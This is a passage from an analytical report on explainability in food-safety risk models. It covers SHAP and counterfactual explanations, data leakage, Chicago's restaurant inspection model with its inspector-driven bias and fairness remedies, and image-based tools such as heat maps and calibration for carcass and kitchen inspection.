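The data contain only reported incidents and no honest consignments, so the networks can estimate what kind of fraud an official is dealing with, but not how likely an ordinary consignment is to be fraudulent. An officer could use them to choose a laboratory test, but they would be of little help in deciding which shipments to inspect.

A table can be easy to read and still have too little data to support it. A table that crossed ten product categories with fifty countries of origin would have 500 rows, which is more than the number of cases Gavai and colleagues had. Many rows would cover few or no cases.

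### Dividing a score among its inputs

The FDA wanted models it could explain, but the one it chose for microbiological hazards in imports is hard to interpret. According to van Meer and colleagues, the agency uses LightGBM, software that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A person can follow one small tree, but not hundreds added together. In practice, analysts get the explanation by running a second calculation on the finished model.

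Some of these calculations describe the model as a whole. To measure permutation importance, an analyst shuffles the values of one input, such as past violations, among the businesses and checks how much worse the predictions become. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input rises. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), a framework for health software, uses both to find dominant inputs and possible sources of bias. It adds other explanation results to the hazard log and safety case, where health organisations record a system's risks. A manager in an inspectorate could keep a similar file.

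An overall ranking doesn't explain why one particular café is on the list. For that, most researchers use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a feature attribution method based on a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the gap between this business's score and the average score. An analyst starts from the average and reveals the business's actual values one at a time, noting how much the expected score changes at each step. The size of a step can depend on what is already known, so the method averages over every possible order. In symbols, the contribution of input i is:

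φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and n is the number of inputs. v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the expected score when i is revealed after S. The contributions always add up to the score minus the average score, which *Privacy-Preserving Model and Preprocessing Verification for Machine Learning* (2025) writes as Σφᵢ = f(x) − f₀.

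Dividing the points system above by ten gives a score that is easy to work by hand:

Score = 0.8 × past serious violations + 0.3 × years since last visit + 0.5 × new owner

For a plain sum like this, the order makes no difference. Each contribution is the weight times the distance from the average business.

| Input | This business | Average business | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
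| Past serious violations | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1.5 = +1.2 |
| Years since last visit | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 = +0.3 |
| New owner (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.1 |
| Score | 2.2 | 0.8 | | Gap: +1.4 |

The last contribution is the most likely to confuse an officer, because ownership counts even though the business has no new owner. It counts because one business in five does have a new owner, which raises the average score by 0.1, and this business is below the average on that input.

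Each contribution depends on which businesses this one is compared with. Suppose the officer wants to know why this business ranks above others already on the list, which average 1.5 past violations, 1.5 years since the last visit and 0.2 for new owner. Their average score is 1.75, and the contributions shrink to +0.4, +0.15 and −0.1. Both breakdowns are correct, so an inspectorate that shows either should say which businesses it used for comparison.

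Analysts can turn these figures into a global ranking of inputs by averaging each input's absolute contribution over all businesses. Here the new-owner input contributes +0.4 for one business in five and −0.1 for the rest, so its average absolute contribution is 0.16. A manager who sees only that average might drop the input as unimportant, although it moves a fifth of the businesses well up the list.

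### What would have to differ

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change in the data that would alter the outcome. If inspectors visit every business that scores above 1.5, the business in the table would have scored 1.4 and avoided selection with one past violation instead of two. A visit earlier this year would not have been enough, because reducing the years since the last visit from 2 to 0 only lowers the score to 1.6.

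The Court of Justice has accepted explanations of this kind, but the business can't undo a past violation. Amarasinghe and colleagues warn that a simple search for the smallest change may produce advice nobody can follow, such as becoming ten years younger. The owner can still use the explanation to check the record for errors. If one of the two violations belongs to the previous tenant, correcting the record takes the business off the list.

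When inspectors visit a fixed number of businesses, such as the 200 with the highest risk scores, the cut-off depends on how other businesses score. A score of 1.4 might be low enough to avoid a visit this year but too high next year. An authority can tell a business what would have kept it off the last list, but it can't promise that the same change will keep it off the next one.

Officers can use counterfactuals too. If a restaurant would drop off the list without its online reviews, the officer knows to check those reviews before anyone visits.

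### What food researchers have explained so far

Most of the food safety work relies on SHAP. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Interpretation of Food Models* (2025), a review, reports that all the food safety studies it analysed under numerical explanations used SHAP on tabular data.

In their food fraud study, Buyuktepe and colleagues trained deep learning models on RASFF alerts and a second database, then applied three explanation tools: SHAP, LIME and the What-If Tool. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions for cases similar to the one being explained, while the What-If Tool lets a user change an input and see how the prediction changes. Sari, Bader-El-Den and Ince (2026), in *Explainable Transformer-Based Modelling for Pathogen-Oriented Food Safety Inspection Grade Prediction*, summarise the results as showing the potential and current limitations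 of these tools in food safety. They attribute the second database to the European Medicines Agency, but "EMA" here almost certainly stands for economically motivated adulteration.

A South Korean model for imported seafood, which Sari and colleagues also describe, is closer to a working risk score. Its developers combined decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and another simple probability model, and reached an AUC of 0.87. SHAP identified the season, the exporting country and characteristics of the importer as factors influencing the score. A manager can judge whether these factors make sense, but an importer can do little about the season.

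*AI-Driven Food Safety Risk Prediction* applied language models to RASFF alerts to classify how serious each one was. SHAP identified *Salmonella*, aflatoxins (toxins from mould), *Listeria* and sulphites as the main reasons for a "serious" rating. Specialists already consider these hazards serious, so the model's reliance on them is reassuring. But someone has usually found the hazard before an alert goes out, so the model can help to sort alerts but not to decide what to inspect.

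Sari and colleagues' study shows how a sensible explanation can hide a problem with the task. They predicted the grades of food inspections in New York State from data that included inspectors' written notes on deficiencies. Their best model, the language model RoBERTa, reached an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases that the model finds. SHAP highlighted words about poor temperature control, pests and unsanitary practices.

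The notes and the grade appear to come from the same visit, so the model largely recovers a judgement the inspector has already made. An authority couldn't use the model to decide where to inspect, because the notes don't exist before the visit. Amarasinghe and colleagues call this data leakage, which means training a model on information it won't have when people use it. They suggest looking for leakage in explanations, and it is visible here because the influential words are inspection findings. Sari and colleagues treat the same words as meaningful signs of hazards, which they also are, and this is probably why the leakage is easy to overlook.

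### How a correct explanation can mislead

Inputs often overlap. Suppose the inspectorate adds the number of follow-up visits to its score, and every serious violation leads to exactly one. The model could have a weight of 0.8 on violations and 0 on follow-ups, or 0.4 on each, and every business would get the same score. But the breakdown for the business in the table would change from +1.2 for violations to +0.6 for violations and +0.6 for follow-ups. Nothing in the data shows which breakdown is right. After a routine retraining, the business might receive a different explanation even though nothing about the business had changed.

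Reporting related inputs together reduces this problem, because the total for violations and follow-ups is 1.2 in both versions. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026), a study of job advertisements that may lead to labour exploitation, adds up SHAP values by category.

An attribution also describes how the model calculates a score, not what causes poor hygiene in a kitchen. The score rises by 0.3 for each year without a visit, but the missed visits don't themselves make the kitchen dirty. New owners may score higher because they run worse kitchens, or because inspectors tend to visit soon after a sale and so find more violations. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) warns that explanations can be accurate in the Shapley sense and still miss the causal reasoning and mislead users.

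Researchers can make this mistake as easily as inspectors. *AI driven discovery of the linkage between climate extremes and food fraud*, from Wageningen, states that dry spells and frosty days have a big influence on reported fraud cases. Adding climate data lowered a Bayesian network's Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes) from 0.23 to 0.21. The models therefore used the weather data, which made the predictions slightly better. Finding out whether drought leads anyone to commit fraud would need a different kind of study.

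Two explanation methods can also give different results without either being wrong. Suppose a model adds 1.0 to the score only if a business has both a past violation and a new owner. For a business with both, SHAP gives each input 0.5 when the baseline is a business with neither. A method that removes one input at a time gives each of them 1.0, because the whole addition disappears when either is missing. An owner who saw the SHAP figures might expect correcting one of the two entries to remove half the addition, but it would remove all of it.

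The review of food models describes an insect classification study that kept only the features that both permutation importance and SHAP ranked highly. This gives a developer a more cautious list, but a business can't use it to decide which of two breakdowns to believe. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest also checking whether SHAP and LIME each give the same result when run twice on the same case.

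Finally, an explanation can be faithful to a score that is wrong. If both violations in the table belong to another business of the same name, the correct score is 0.6, which is below the average, but the breakdown still accurately shows how the 2.2 was calculated. The owner would notice the mistake at once, but the officer would notice it only if she opened the file.

Low scores have the same weakness. Say an inspector visited a restaurant last month and didn't notice that it had mice. The restaurant's score is about 0, with contributions of −0.4 for having no recorded violations, −0.3 for the recent visit and −0.1 for not having a new owner. Each contribution follows correctly from the record, and anyone is unlikely to ask for them because the restaurant isn't on the list.

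### Readable models or explained ones?

The main argument for readable models is that the model is its own explanation. An explanation of a complex model is usually an approximation, and someone has to check it against the model. This matters most in court. Van Meer and colleagues, relying on a 2019 article, think explainable AI is not yet mature enough to withstand questioning in a lawsuit. A points system can be shown to a judge, and outsiders can examine it, as they could the model Chicago published for its restaurant inspections.

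Supporters of readable models sometimes overstate how much readability helps. Most of the misleading explanations above came from a score with three inputs that anyone can calculate. Even a simple model can use overlapping inputs, incorrect records and factors that don't cause the risk.

Readable models also take work to build. Amarasinghe and colleagues note that they often depend on a few carefully prepared inputs, which are difficult to produce from the many sources and time periods in government data. Readable models may also identify fewer violations. An inspectorate needs figures from food data to judge how many fewer, and these are scarce.

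Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions*, report one of the largest gaps. They collected more than 11 million Chinese food test results and forecast, one month ahead, whether fresh food in a city would be high-risk. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached an accuracy of 0.83 and an F1 score of 0.37. Their own model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots), reached 0.90 and 0.62. The models differed more in the share of high-risk cases they found than in accuracy. XGBoost found only 32 percent, while the reported figures imply that the transformer found a little over half. The test left out city-months whose true risk was unclear, so both models would probably do worse in daily use.

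But XGBoost isn't a readable model either, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare it with one that is. The New York study's gap between LightGBM (0.92) and RoBERTa (0.96) is also a gap between two models that aren't readable. Gavai and colleagues present Bayesian networks as a powerful alternative to unexplainable models, but they don't report how their network compares with a complex model. A comparison of simple and complex models for restaurant inspections in Boston found that they performed almost equally, but results from one city don't show whether the same is true for border checks or laboratory data.

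Greater accuracy also does little good if officials don't use it. In Hangzhou in October 2024, Wang and colleagues tested their scores on 100 batches of samples chosen under a plan that officials drew up themselves and 100 chosen under a plan that used the model. The model-guided plan found 11 violations and the manual plan found 9, a difference that could easily be chance. Officials had treated the scores as a yes-or-no threshold. They took 14 batches from wholesale markets, which scored 0.18, and almost the same number, 15, from farmers' markets, which had the highest score. The wholesale markets produced no violations and the farmers' markets produced three. Wang and colleagues suggest training and explainable AI as remedies. Training seems the better place to start, because officials didn't know how much more attention a high score deserved, and they could not have learned that from a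 list of inputs.

An inspectorate can measure the gap by training a readable model, such as a points system, and a complex one on older records. It can then use later inspections with known results to count how many violators each model would have placed among the visits it had capacity to make. Results exist only for businesses that were inspected, which limits this test, so including some randomly chosen visits would make it more reliable. If the complex model finds 60 violators in the district's 200 visits and the points system finds 58, the points system is probably the better choice, since officers can check it and businesses can dispute it. If the points system finds only 40, the inspectorate would be leaving 20 more violators unvisited for the sake of readability. That would be hard to defend if the score only decides where an inspector goes, because she still has to find the violation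 herself, but easier to defend if the score keeps an importer's goods at the port.

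## What did examining Chicago's inspection model reveal?

In 2015, Chicago's health department began using a model to decide which restaurants to inspect first. The model is a logistic regression simple enough to print in a short table, and the city published its code and data. Two groups of outside researchers have since examined it and found that its most influential input was the inspector, so a high score could result from a strict inspector as easily as from a dirty kitchen.

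### The model and the city's test

Chicago has more than 15,000 food establishments and about three dozen inspectors, according to *Food Inspection Forecasting*, the city's public account of the project. Most establishments are due for two unannounced routine inspections a year, and the model changes only the order of the inspections. The director of food protection considers the model's scores together with expert knowledge and practical limits when drawing up the schedules, and the inspectors don't see the scores.

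The model predicts whether an inspector will cite an establishment for at least one of 14 critical violations, such as food kept at an unsafe temperature. It does not distinguish among the 14, so inadequate toilets count as much as cross-contamination. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) lists the inputs and their coefficients. The training data covered 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014, and 14.1 percent of them led to a critical citation.

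| Input | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Group to which the inspector belongs (six groups) | −1.306 to +1.555 |
| Critical violation at the last inspection | +0.427 |
| Serious violation at the last inspection | +0.302 |
| Alcohol licence | +0.411 |
| Tobacco licence | +0.171 |
| Business licence more than four years old | −0.164 |
| Time since the last inspection | +0.097 per year |
| High temperature on the day | +0.005 per degree Fahrenheit |
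| Nearby burglaries | +0.002 |
| Nearby sanitation complaints | +0.002 |
| Nearby requests for new garbage carts | −0.004 |

The coefficients can't be compared directly because the inputs have different units. The temperature coefficient is small per degree, but a day that is 50 degrees hotter adds 0.25, more than a tobacco licence does. The second re-analysis, *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021), lists the two coefficients for past violations the other way round, but a restaurant with both kinds of violation gets 0.729 in either case.

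The city tested the model on 1,637 visits that inspectors had already made in September and October 2014. The inspectors had worked in their usual order and cited 258 establishments for critical violations. Analysts re-sorted the same visits by risk score, kept the number of visits per day unchanged, and checked when inspectors would have reached each of the 258. In the real order, inspectors found 141 of them (55 percent) in the first half of the period. In the model's order, they would have found 178 (69 percent) in that time, and they would have found violations about seven and a half days earlier on average.

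The standard deviation around that average was 25 days, and some restaurants with critical violations would have been inspected later than they actually were. The test also assumes that a restaurant cited in late October would have received the same citation in early September. Kannan and colleagues doubt this. In 8,783 inspections of the 51 most common restaurant chains, they found that inspectors cited more temperature-related violations in warmer months.

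### The inspector outweighs the restaurant's record

To protect the inspectors' identities, the city sorted them into six groups with similar citation habits and named the groups after Chicago's train lines. Kannan and colleagues report how often each group cited a critical violation in the training data.

| Inspector group | Coefficient | Inspections | Share with a critical citation |
|---|---|---|---|
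| Purple | +1.555 | 1,174 | 40.6% |
| Blue | +0.950 | 2,897 | 26.5% |
| Orange | +0.202 | 3,769 | 13.6% |
| Green | −0.244 | 4,595 | 9.5% |
| Yellow | −0.697 | 2,762 | 5.8% |
| Brown | −1.306 | 1,878 | 2.4% |

Take a restaurant with a clean record whose other inputs give it a 10 percent risk before the model adds the inspector. A purple inspector multiplies its odds by 4.7, and a brown one divides them by 3.7. The model would then estimate these risks:

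| | Clean record | Critical and serious violations last time |
|---|---|---|
| Purple inspector | 34% | 52% |
| Brown inspector | 3% | 6% |

The clean restaurant with a purple inspector ranks far ahead of the restaurant with two kinds of past violation and a brown inspector. In the city's test, the model similarly placed all 99 establishments in the purple group among the first 234 of the 1,637 visits, although inspectors cited only 43 of them. Kannan and colleagues consider this unfair because restaurants have no control over who inspects them, and advised the city to drop the inspector input.

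The sources disagree about which inspector the input describes. Kannan and colleagues write that it is the one who made the previous visit. The city lists "Inspector assigned" among its predictors, and Singh and colleagues also treat the input as the inspector who conducts the visit being predicted. Either way, the input describes someone other than the restaurant's owner, but the problem is clearer in the second version because the model would be predicting what a particular inspector is about to write.

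The table of citation rates allows a rough check of how much of the city's result could have come from the inspectors alone. If an analyst sorted the 17,075 training inspections only by inspector group, from purple to brown, the first half would contain about 76 percent of the critical citations. This figure is inflated because the city formed the groups from the inspectors' records, and it isn't directly comparable with the 69 percent in the later test. Still, it shows that a schedule can score very well on the city's measure without any information about which kitchens are dirty.

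### Why does an inspector's identity predict a citation?

Purple inspectors might work in parts of the city with worse kitchens, or they might cite violations more readily than their colleagues. If the first explanation were right, which inspector visited would be a crude but legitimate sign of risk.

Singh and colleagues could separate the two because most establishments had been inspected by more than one group. At those establishments, purple inspectors cited critical violations in 40.2 percent of inspections and brown inspectors in 2.5 percent, almost exactly their overall rates. But purple and brown inspectors may have shared different restaurants with their colleagues, so the researchers also compared successive inspections of the same restaurant. Purple inspectors cited a critical violation after a brown inspector had cited none much more often than the reverse. It is hard to see why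 kitchens would so regularly get worse just before a purple inspector arrived, so most of the difference seems to come from the inspectors.

The model learned from citations, and a citation requires two things: a violation in the kitchen, and an inspector who notices it and writes it down. If inspectors never cite a violation that isn't there, then

P(citation) = P(violation) × P(inspector records it, given a violation)

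Suppose half of all kitchens have a critical violation, whoever inspects them. An inspector who records 80 percent of these violations will cite 40 percent of kitchens, and one who records 5 percent will cite 2.5 percent, which are roughly the purple and brown rates. The same rates would arise if both inspectors recorded every violation but one had much cleaner kitchens to inspect. An analyst can't tell which is true from the citations alone, and a model trained on them will learn the probability that a kitchen has a violation multiplied by the probability that the inspector records it.

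This problem is separate from selective labels. Inspectors did visit these restaurants, but their records may still be a poor match for conditions in the kitchen. Chicago warns users of its public *Food Inspections* dataset that the results reflect what the inspector identified and reported at the time.

Singh and colleagues point out that inspectors have discretion, and some help an owner fix a problem during the visit instead of citing it. A low citation rate therefore does not necessarily mean that an inspector is careless. The food may end up as safe as it would have after a citation, but the model will learn that the restaurant was low-risk.

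Inspectors differ outside Chicago too. Jones and colleagues (2004) found wide variation among 190 Tennessee inspectors who had each carried out at least 100 inspections, as Kannan and colleagues note. The same inspector can also vary. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) found that citations fall by about 3 percent with each further inspection in a day. At that rate, an inspector would cite about 11 percent fewer violations on the fifth visit than on the first, even if the kitchens were equally dirty. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that an inspector who is new to a restaurant reports more violations than one who returns.

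These effects are small beside the sixteenfold gap between Chicago's purple and brown groups, but they could distort a test of a model. If a department sends inspectors to the highest-scoring restaurants first each morning, the inspectors will cite more violations there partly because they are less tired. Kannan and colleagues raise the related worry that an inspector who notices that a restaurant comes early in the schedule may guess that it has a high score and look harder.

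### Which parts of the city wait longer?

Kannan and colleagues were concerned about fairness to restaurants, while Singh and colleagues asked whether the model is fair to the people who eat in them. They reasoned that an early inspection benefits nearby residents because it can end a dangerous practice before someone gets ill.

They therefore measured fairness as time to detection. Let T be the number of days from the start of a period until an inspection, A the part of the city where the restaurant is, and Y = 1 an inspection that finds a critical violation. A schedule is fair on this measure if

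E[T | A = a, Y = 1]

is the same for every area a. In words, inspectors should take the same average time to find critical violations everywhere. If they take 30 days across the whole city but 40 days on one side of it, residents there wait ten days longer. The researchers also compared the time to all inspections, whatever the result.

The researchers repeated the city's re-sorting for 16 periods of 60 days, so their results are more robust than those of a single two-month test. Under the real schedule, all nine of Chicago's "sides", or major regions, had detection times close to the average. Under the model's order, detection was faster than average in four sides and slower in five, and two of those five waited at least ten days longer than average.

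Where the inspectors worked largely explains the pattern. Inspectors in the purple group made 98 percent of their visits in the Far North, North and Central areas. The brown group made 80 percent of its visits in the Northwest, West, Southwest and Far Southwest. When the model scheduled the purple group's inspections earlier, it brought forward inspections across whole neighbourhoods. Detection times and overall inspection times shifted together, so most of the gain in the favoured areas came from inspecting everything there sooner rather than from picking out the worst kitchens.

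The researchers expected racial differences too, because Chicago is highly segregated. They found only small effects by race and income, which they treat as a null result. Their method assigns each restaurant to the people who live around it, a rough approximation, especially for a restaurant in the business district that serves mostly commuters.

### Six remedies and what they cost

Singh and colleagues tried four ways of retraining the model and two ways of using the existing one differently.

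| Remedy | Gaps between inspector groups | Gaps between parts of the city |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the inspector input | Smaller, but purple still came first and brown last | No clear improvement |
| Retrain with a limit on how closely scores can follow the inspector group | Much smaller | Smaller, but still substantial |
| Retrain to treat two broad groups, high-citing and low-citing, equally | Larger than with the limit | Closer to the result with the limit |
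| Retrain with guarantees for any possible group | Similar to the result with the limit | Smaller, but still substantial |
| Keep the model, but set the inspector input to zero when scoring | Similar to the result with guarantees for any group | Similar to the result with guarantees for any group |
| Keep the model, but sort each inspector group's visits separately | Almost none between purple and brown | Gap between North and Northwest closed |

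The weak result of the first remedy is the most instructive, because that remedy is the obvious repair and the one Kannan and colleagues had recommended. Singh and colleagues attribute the result to other inputs that correlate with the inspector group. Past violations are a likely example. If a purple inspector also made the last visit, the restaurant is more likely to have a critical violation on record, so the score still indirectly reflects the inspector's strictness.

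Sorting each group's visits separately avoids comparing restaurants across inspectors. Brown and purple inspectors each visit the riskiest places on their own lists first. This is also more practical than the model's order, which would have had the purple group finish two months of work in little more than a week at the test's pace of about 38 visits per working day. Nobody had said what the purple inspectors would do afterwards, or whether the results would be the same if other inspectors took over some of their visits.

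Singh and colleagues plotted fairness against the average time to find a critical violation, but they do not state how many days each remedy added. The original model's schedule was the fastest and the least fair to inspector groups, while the real schedule was the slowest and the fairest. The two remedies that kept the original model gave the best compromises between speed and fairness, and neither was clearly better. When fairness was measured between parts of the city, the retrained models did worse, since another schedule was about as fast and had more equal waiting times.

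Some of the original gain in speed came from scheduling strict inspectors first, which brings forward citations but not necessarily the discovery of the worst kitchens. An authority therefore shouldn't treat all of the lost speed as a loss to public health. Singh and colleagues make the same point, and suggest that some restaurants that passed a brown inspection probably deserve more scrutiny than many that failed a purple one.

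The fairness measure has the same weakness, because it counts only violations that an inspector cited. If an inspector in the brown group overlooks a dangerous refrigerator, the average detection time leaves out that violation. Two neighbourhoods could have identical detection times even if inspectors found most of the violations in one and hardly any in the other. Changing the order of visits can't fix this. The city would need to send different inspectors to the same restaurants, or train inspectors to apply the food code consistently.

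### Did the model work after 2015?

The city's result came from re-sorted records, so it did not show whether the model would speed up detection in practice. Kannan and colleagues investigated this using 50,462 routine inspections and 17,088 inspections prompted by complaints, dated January 2010 to June 2018. They reasoned that if the department was catching problems sooner, inspectors would find critical violations at least as often as before in routine inspections and no more often than before in complaint inspections.

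Both rates rose after January 2015. In routine inspections, citations increased for five kinds of critical violation, including unsafe food temperatures, and decreased for one, cross-contamination. The researchers suggested that restaurants opening and closing, or better training for inspectors, might explain the change. Health department staff told them the cause could be changes the department had made after feedback from the state. The comparison therefore can't establish whether the model helped.

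Citation rates would be a doubtful test even without these other changes. If the department inspects every restaurant once during a cycle, a better order helps it find violations sooner but leaves their total about the same. Kannan and colleagues also compare routine inspections with FINDER, the system by Sadilek and colleagues that uses web searches and location data. From November 2016 to March 2017, 52.3 percent of the inspections prompted by FINDER found a critical violation, compared with 22.7 percent of routine ones. But FINDER prompted only 132 inspections, of which about 69 found a critical violation, while more than 2,100 of the 9,495 routine inspections did.

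The department also did not inspect every establishment on time. According to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Follow-Up Report on CDPH Food Establishment Inspection Audit*, the department's inspectors made the required number of routine visits to only 43.9 percent of high-risk establishments, 80.1 percent of medium-risk ones and 24.8 percent of low-risk ones. Kannan and colleagues considered a feedback loop less likely because the model only sets the order of inspections and every establishment gets one. The missed visits weaken that argument, because an establishment near the bottom of the order may not be inspected at all when inspectors run out of time. The audit figures don't show whether low-scoring restaurants missed more visits than others.

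### Who was in a position to notice?

The city's accuracy figures could not have revealed the problem, because they measured the model's predictions against citations that were themselves shaped by the inspectors' habits. Knowing the inspector does improve predictions of those citations, so an analyst who judged the model only by how many citations it brought forward would have had good reason to keep the inspector as an input.

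The coefficients raised the question of whether the inspector effect came from the inspectors themselves or from the areas they covered, but did not answer it. If the department had shown its food protection director a feature attribution for one restaurant, she would have seen that the inspector group raised the score a great deal. From that single case, she could reasonably have concluded that the inspector covered a bad area. To rule out that explanation, Singh and colleagues needed thousands of inspections, including many in which different inspectors had visited the same restaurant.

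The city openly listed the inspector among the model's predictors, and its developers must have known that inspectors differed, since they had grouped them accordingly. The outside researchers brought time, a different question and no stake in the result, but they needed more than the published files. Kannan and colleagues learned about the state's feedback only by meeting city staff, and Singh and colleagues could not sort visits for individual inspectors because the public data identified only the groups. A business or resident without the researchers' skills would have learned very little from the code.

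It is unclear whether Chicago still uses the model. The city introduced a new food code in July 2018, which changed the violations that the original model was trained to predict. In a slide presentation, the City of Chicago (2019) still described an algorithm for prioritising inspections, now aimed at "Priority" violations under the new code. Its 13 data points still included the inspector, listed as "Sanitarian Assigned". They also included ward and zip code, which were not in the published model, so the department may have been running a different version by then.

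## What counts as an explanation when the model reads images, sensor data or text?

Outsiders could question Chicago's restaurant model because its inputs had names, so anyone could ask why a tobacco licence should raise a score. The inputs to an image model are pixels, and a colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers. A feature attribution could correctly give each number its share of the output, as Shapley values do for a risk score, but no inspector could use it. A pixel in the same position may show a pig's liver in one photograph and the wall behind it in the next.

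Sensor data cause a similar problem. A hyperspectral camera records light at a hundred or more wavelengths for each pixel. Neighbouring wavelengths carry almost the same information, so there are many equally valid ways to divide their contribution to the model's output. A chemist might recognise 970 nanometres as a wavelength that water absorbs, but an officer inspecting a pallet of spinach learns nothing from being told that it contributed +0.04.

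As van Meer and colleagues explain, engineers using older machine learning choose which characteristics the model considers, such as an apple's colour to predict its ripeness, while deep learning often works directly from raw data. Nobody has named the patterns it finds, so developers offer other kinds of explanation. Most of these do more to show a reviewer where to look than to explain why the model gave its answer.

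### Heat maps and marked regions

A heat map colours the parts of an image that affected the output most. The simplest way to make one is to cover a patch of the image, run the model again and note how far the output falls:

importance of a patch = output for the full image − output with the patch covered

Suppose a model gives a photograph of a carcass a score of 0.90 for having an abscess. Covering the shoulder lowers the score to 0.35, so the shoulder gets an importance of 0.55. Covering the ham lowers it only to 0.88, so the ham gets 0.02, and the inspector knows to look at the shoulder. But if both places have an abscess, covering one leaves the other in view, and the score may stay near 0.90 each time. The map of importance values is then almost blank, even though this carcass is in worse condition.

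Covering patches one by one takes many runs per image. Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, works from the network's internal calculations. Late in the network, the picture has become a coarse grid with many channels, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM works out how much the output would rise if a channel's values rose, uses that as the channel's weight, and adds the weighted channels together:

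heat map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

Aₖ is channel k and αₖ is its weight. The grid is often only 7 by 7 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The software smooths the cells, which makes the result look more precise than it is.

Some saliency maps have little to do with what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers. Several methods still produced nearly the same maps, because they mostly traced the edges of objects. Grad-CAM passed this test, but even a method that passes shows only which part of the image mattered, not why. If a bruise overlaps a faecal stain, the map highlights both and doesn't show whether the model responded to the stain, which is the only contamination problem. Most studies of whether such maps help people notice errors come from medical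 imaging.

Many detection models also draw a box or outline around what they have found. Developers train them on images in which people have drawn the boxes, and measure success by dividing the area that the model's box and the person's box share by the total area the two cover. The box is part of the output, so it doesn't explain the model's decision, but it makes a flag quick to check. However, a reviewer who looks only inside the boxes will miss any lesion the model failed to mark.

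### Similar past cases and stated confidence

A system can also show the reviewer earlier images that resemble the new one. The network turns every image into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and the software finds the stored images whose lists are closest to the new image's. If veterinarians confirmed abscesses in nine of the ten closest images, the reviewer can look at them and judge for herself whether the new image shows the same thing.

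The model calculates the resemblance, however, and may base it on the lighting or the make of camera. The archive also contains only cases that someone has labelled, including any labelling mistakes. Ten old photographs with the same wrong label would make an error by the model look correct.

Confidence is the least informative of these aids about reasons, but it can be the most useful for deciding what to check. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 90 percent of the images it scores at 0.9 really show the hazard. Neural networks are often overconfident. If only 70 percent of those images turn out to show it, developers can correct the model by dividing its internal score z by a constant T before converting it into a probability:

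p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A probability of 0.90 corresponds to a z of about 2.2. Setting T to 2.6 lowers the probability to 0.70 without changing the order of the cases.

A model calibrated in one abattoir may not be calibrated in another where lesions are more or less common. If a model is calibrated where one carcass in ten has a certain lesion, a carcass that gets an output of 0.90 there should get about 0.45 in a plant where only one in a hundred has the lesion. The model will still output 0.90 unless someone corrects it for the new plant. Checking only flagged carcasses also doesn't show whether two in a hundred of the carcasses with an output of 0.02 have the lesion.

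### Cameras over carcasses

Cameras suit abattoirs because the line is fast and much of the inspection is visual. Uzunov and Angeleska (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) in food safety and quality*, cite detection rates above 95 percent for defects and contaminants, well above those of human inspectors on fast lines. Studies of carcass lesions show more modest results.

In *Tailception* (2019), Brünger and colleagues had three trained observers score tail lesions, a sign of poor welfare, in pictures of 13,124 pigs on a four-point scale. One network found the tail in the picture and a second scored it. The second network agreed with the human observer in 74 percent of cases on lesions and 95 percent on missing tails. The observers agreed with each other 80 percent of the time on lesions and 94 percent on missing tails. The network was therefore nearly as consistent with the observers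 as they were with one another, and some of its apparent errors may have been the observers' mistakes.

*Scoring pleurisy in slaughtered pigs using convolutional neural networks* (Trachtman and colleagues, 2020) reported 85.5 percent accuracy in separating half carcasses with pleurisy, an inflammation around the lungs, from healthy ones. The system recognised severe cases better than mild ones. Missing a mild case is less harmful than missing a severe one, but a person would also be more likely to notice the severe cases without help.

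Neither result measures agreement with an official veterinarian at work. Brünger and colleagues' observers scored pictures, while a veterinarian can turn over an organ, feel it or cut into it. When lesions are rare, agreement, like accuracy, can also be high even if the camera misses many of them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 carcasses have a serious lesion, and a camera flags 150 carcasses, 80 of them correctly. Its findings match a perfect veterinarian's on 99.1 percent of carcasses, but it misses one in five of the carcasses with a serious lesion.

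EU law makes an official veterinarian responsible for the decisions that follow inspection after slaughter. Article 18 of Regulation 2017/625 requires the veterinarian to carry out the inspection or have an official auxiliary do it under the veterinarian's supervision or responsibility. Under Implementing Regulation 2019/627, the routine inspection of pigs is visual, with feeling and cutting added when there are signs of a possible risk. A camera could help spot those signs, but it can't replace the auxiliary, whom the law defines as a person, or declare meat fit to eat.

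The wording still allows a weak arrangement. A veterinarian could look only at the carcasses the camera flagged, sign for the whole shift's carcasses, and remain formally responsible for the ones they had not looked at.

### Cameras in restaurant kitchens

For years, Chinese regulators have encouraged restaurants and school canteens to let customers and officials see into their kitchens, often by streaming video. Some local authorities add software that flags a missing hat or mask, smoking, an uncovered bin or a rat. Uzunov and Angeleska describe similar cameras that food companies use to check hand hygiene and protective clothing.

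Arrangements differ between cities, but the system typically sends a still image or short clip to the business, to officials at the local market regulator, or to both, and someone looks at it before the authority orders a correction or sends an inspector. An official doesn't need a heat map to see that a cook's head is uncovered, so the image or clip serves as the explanation.

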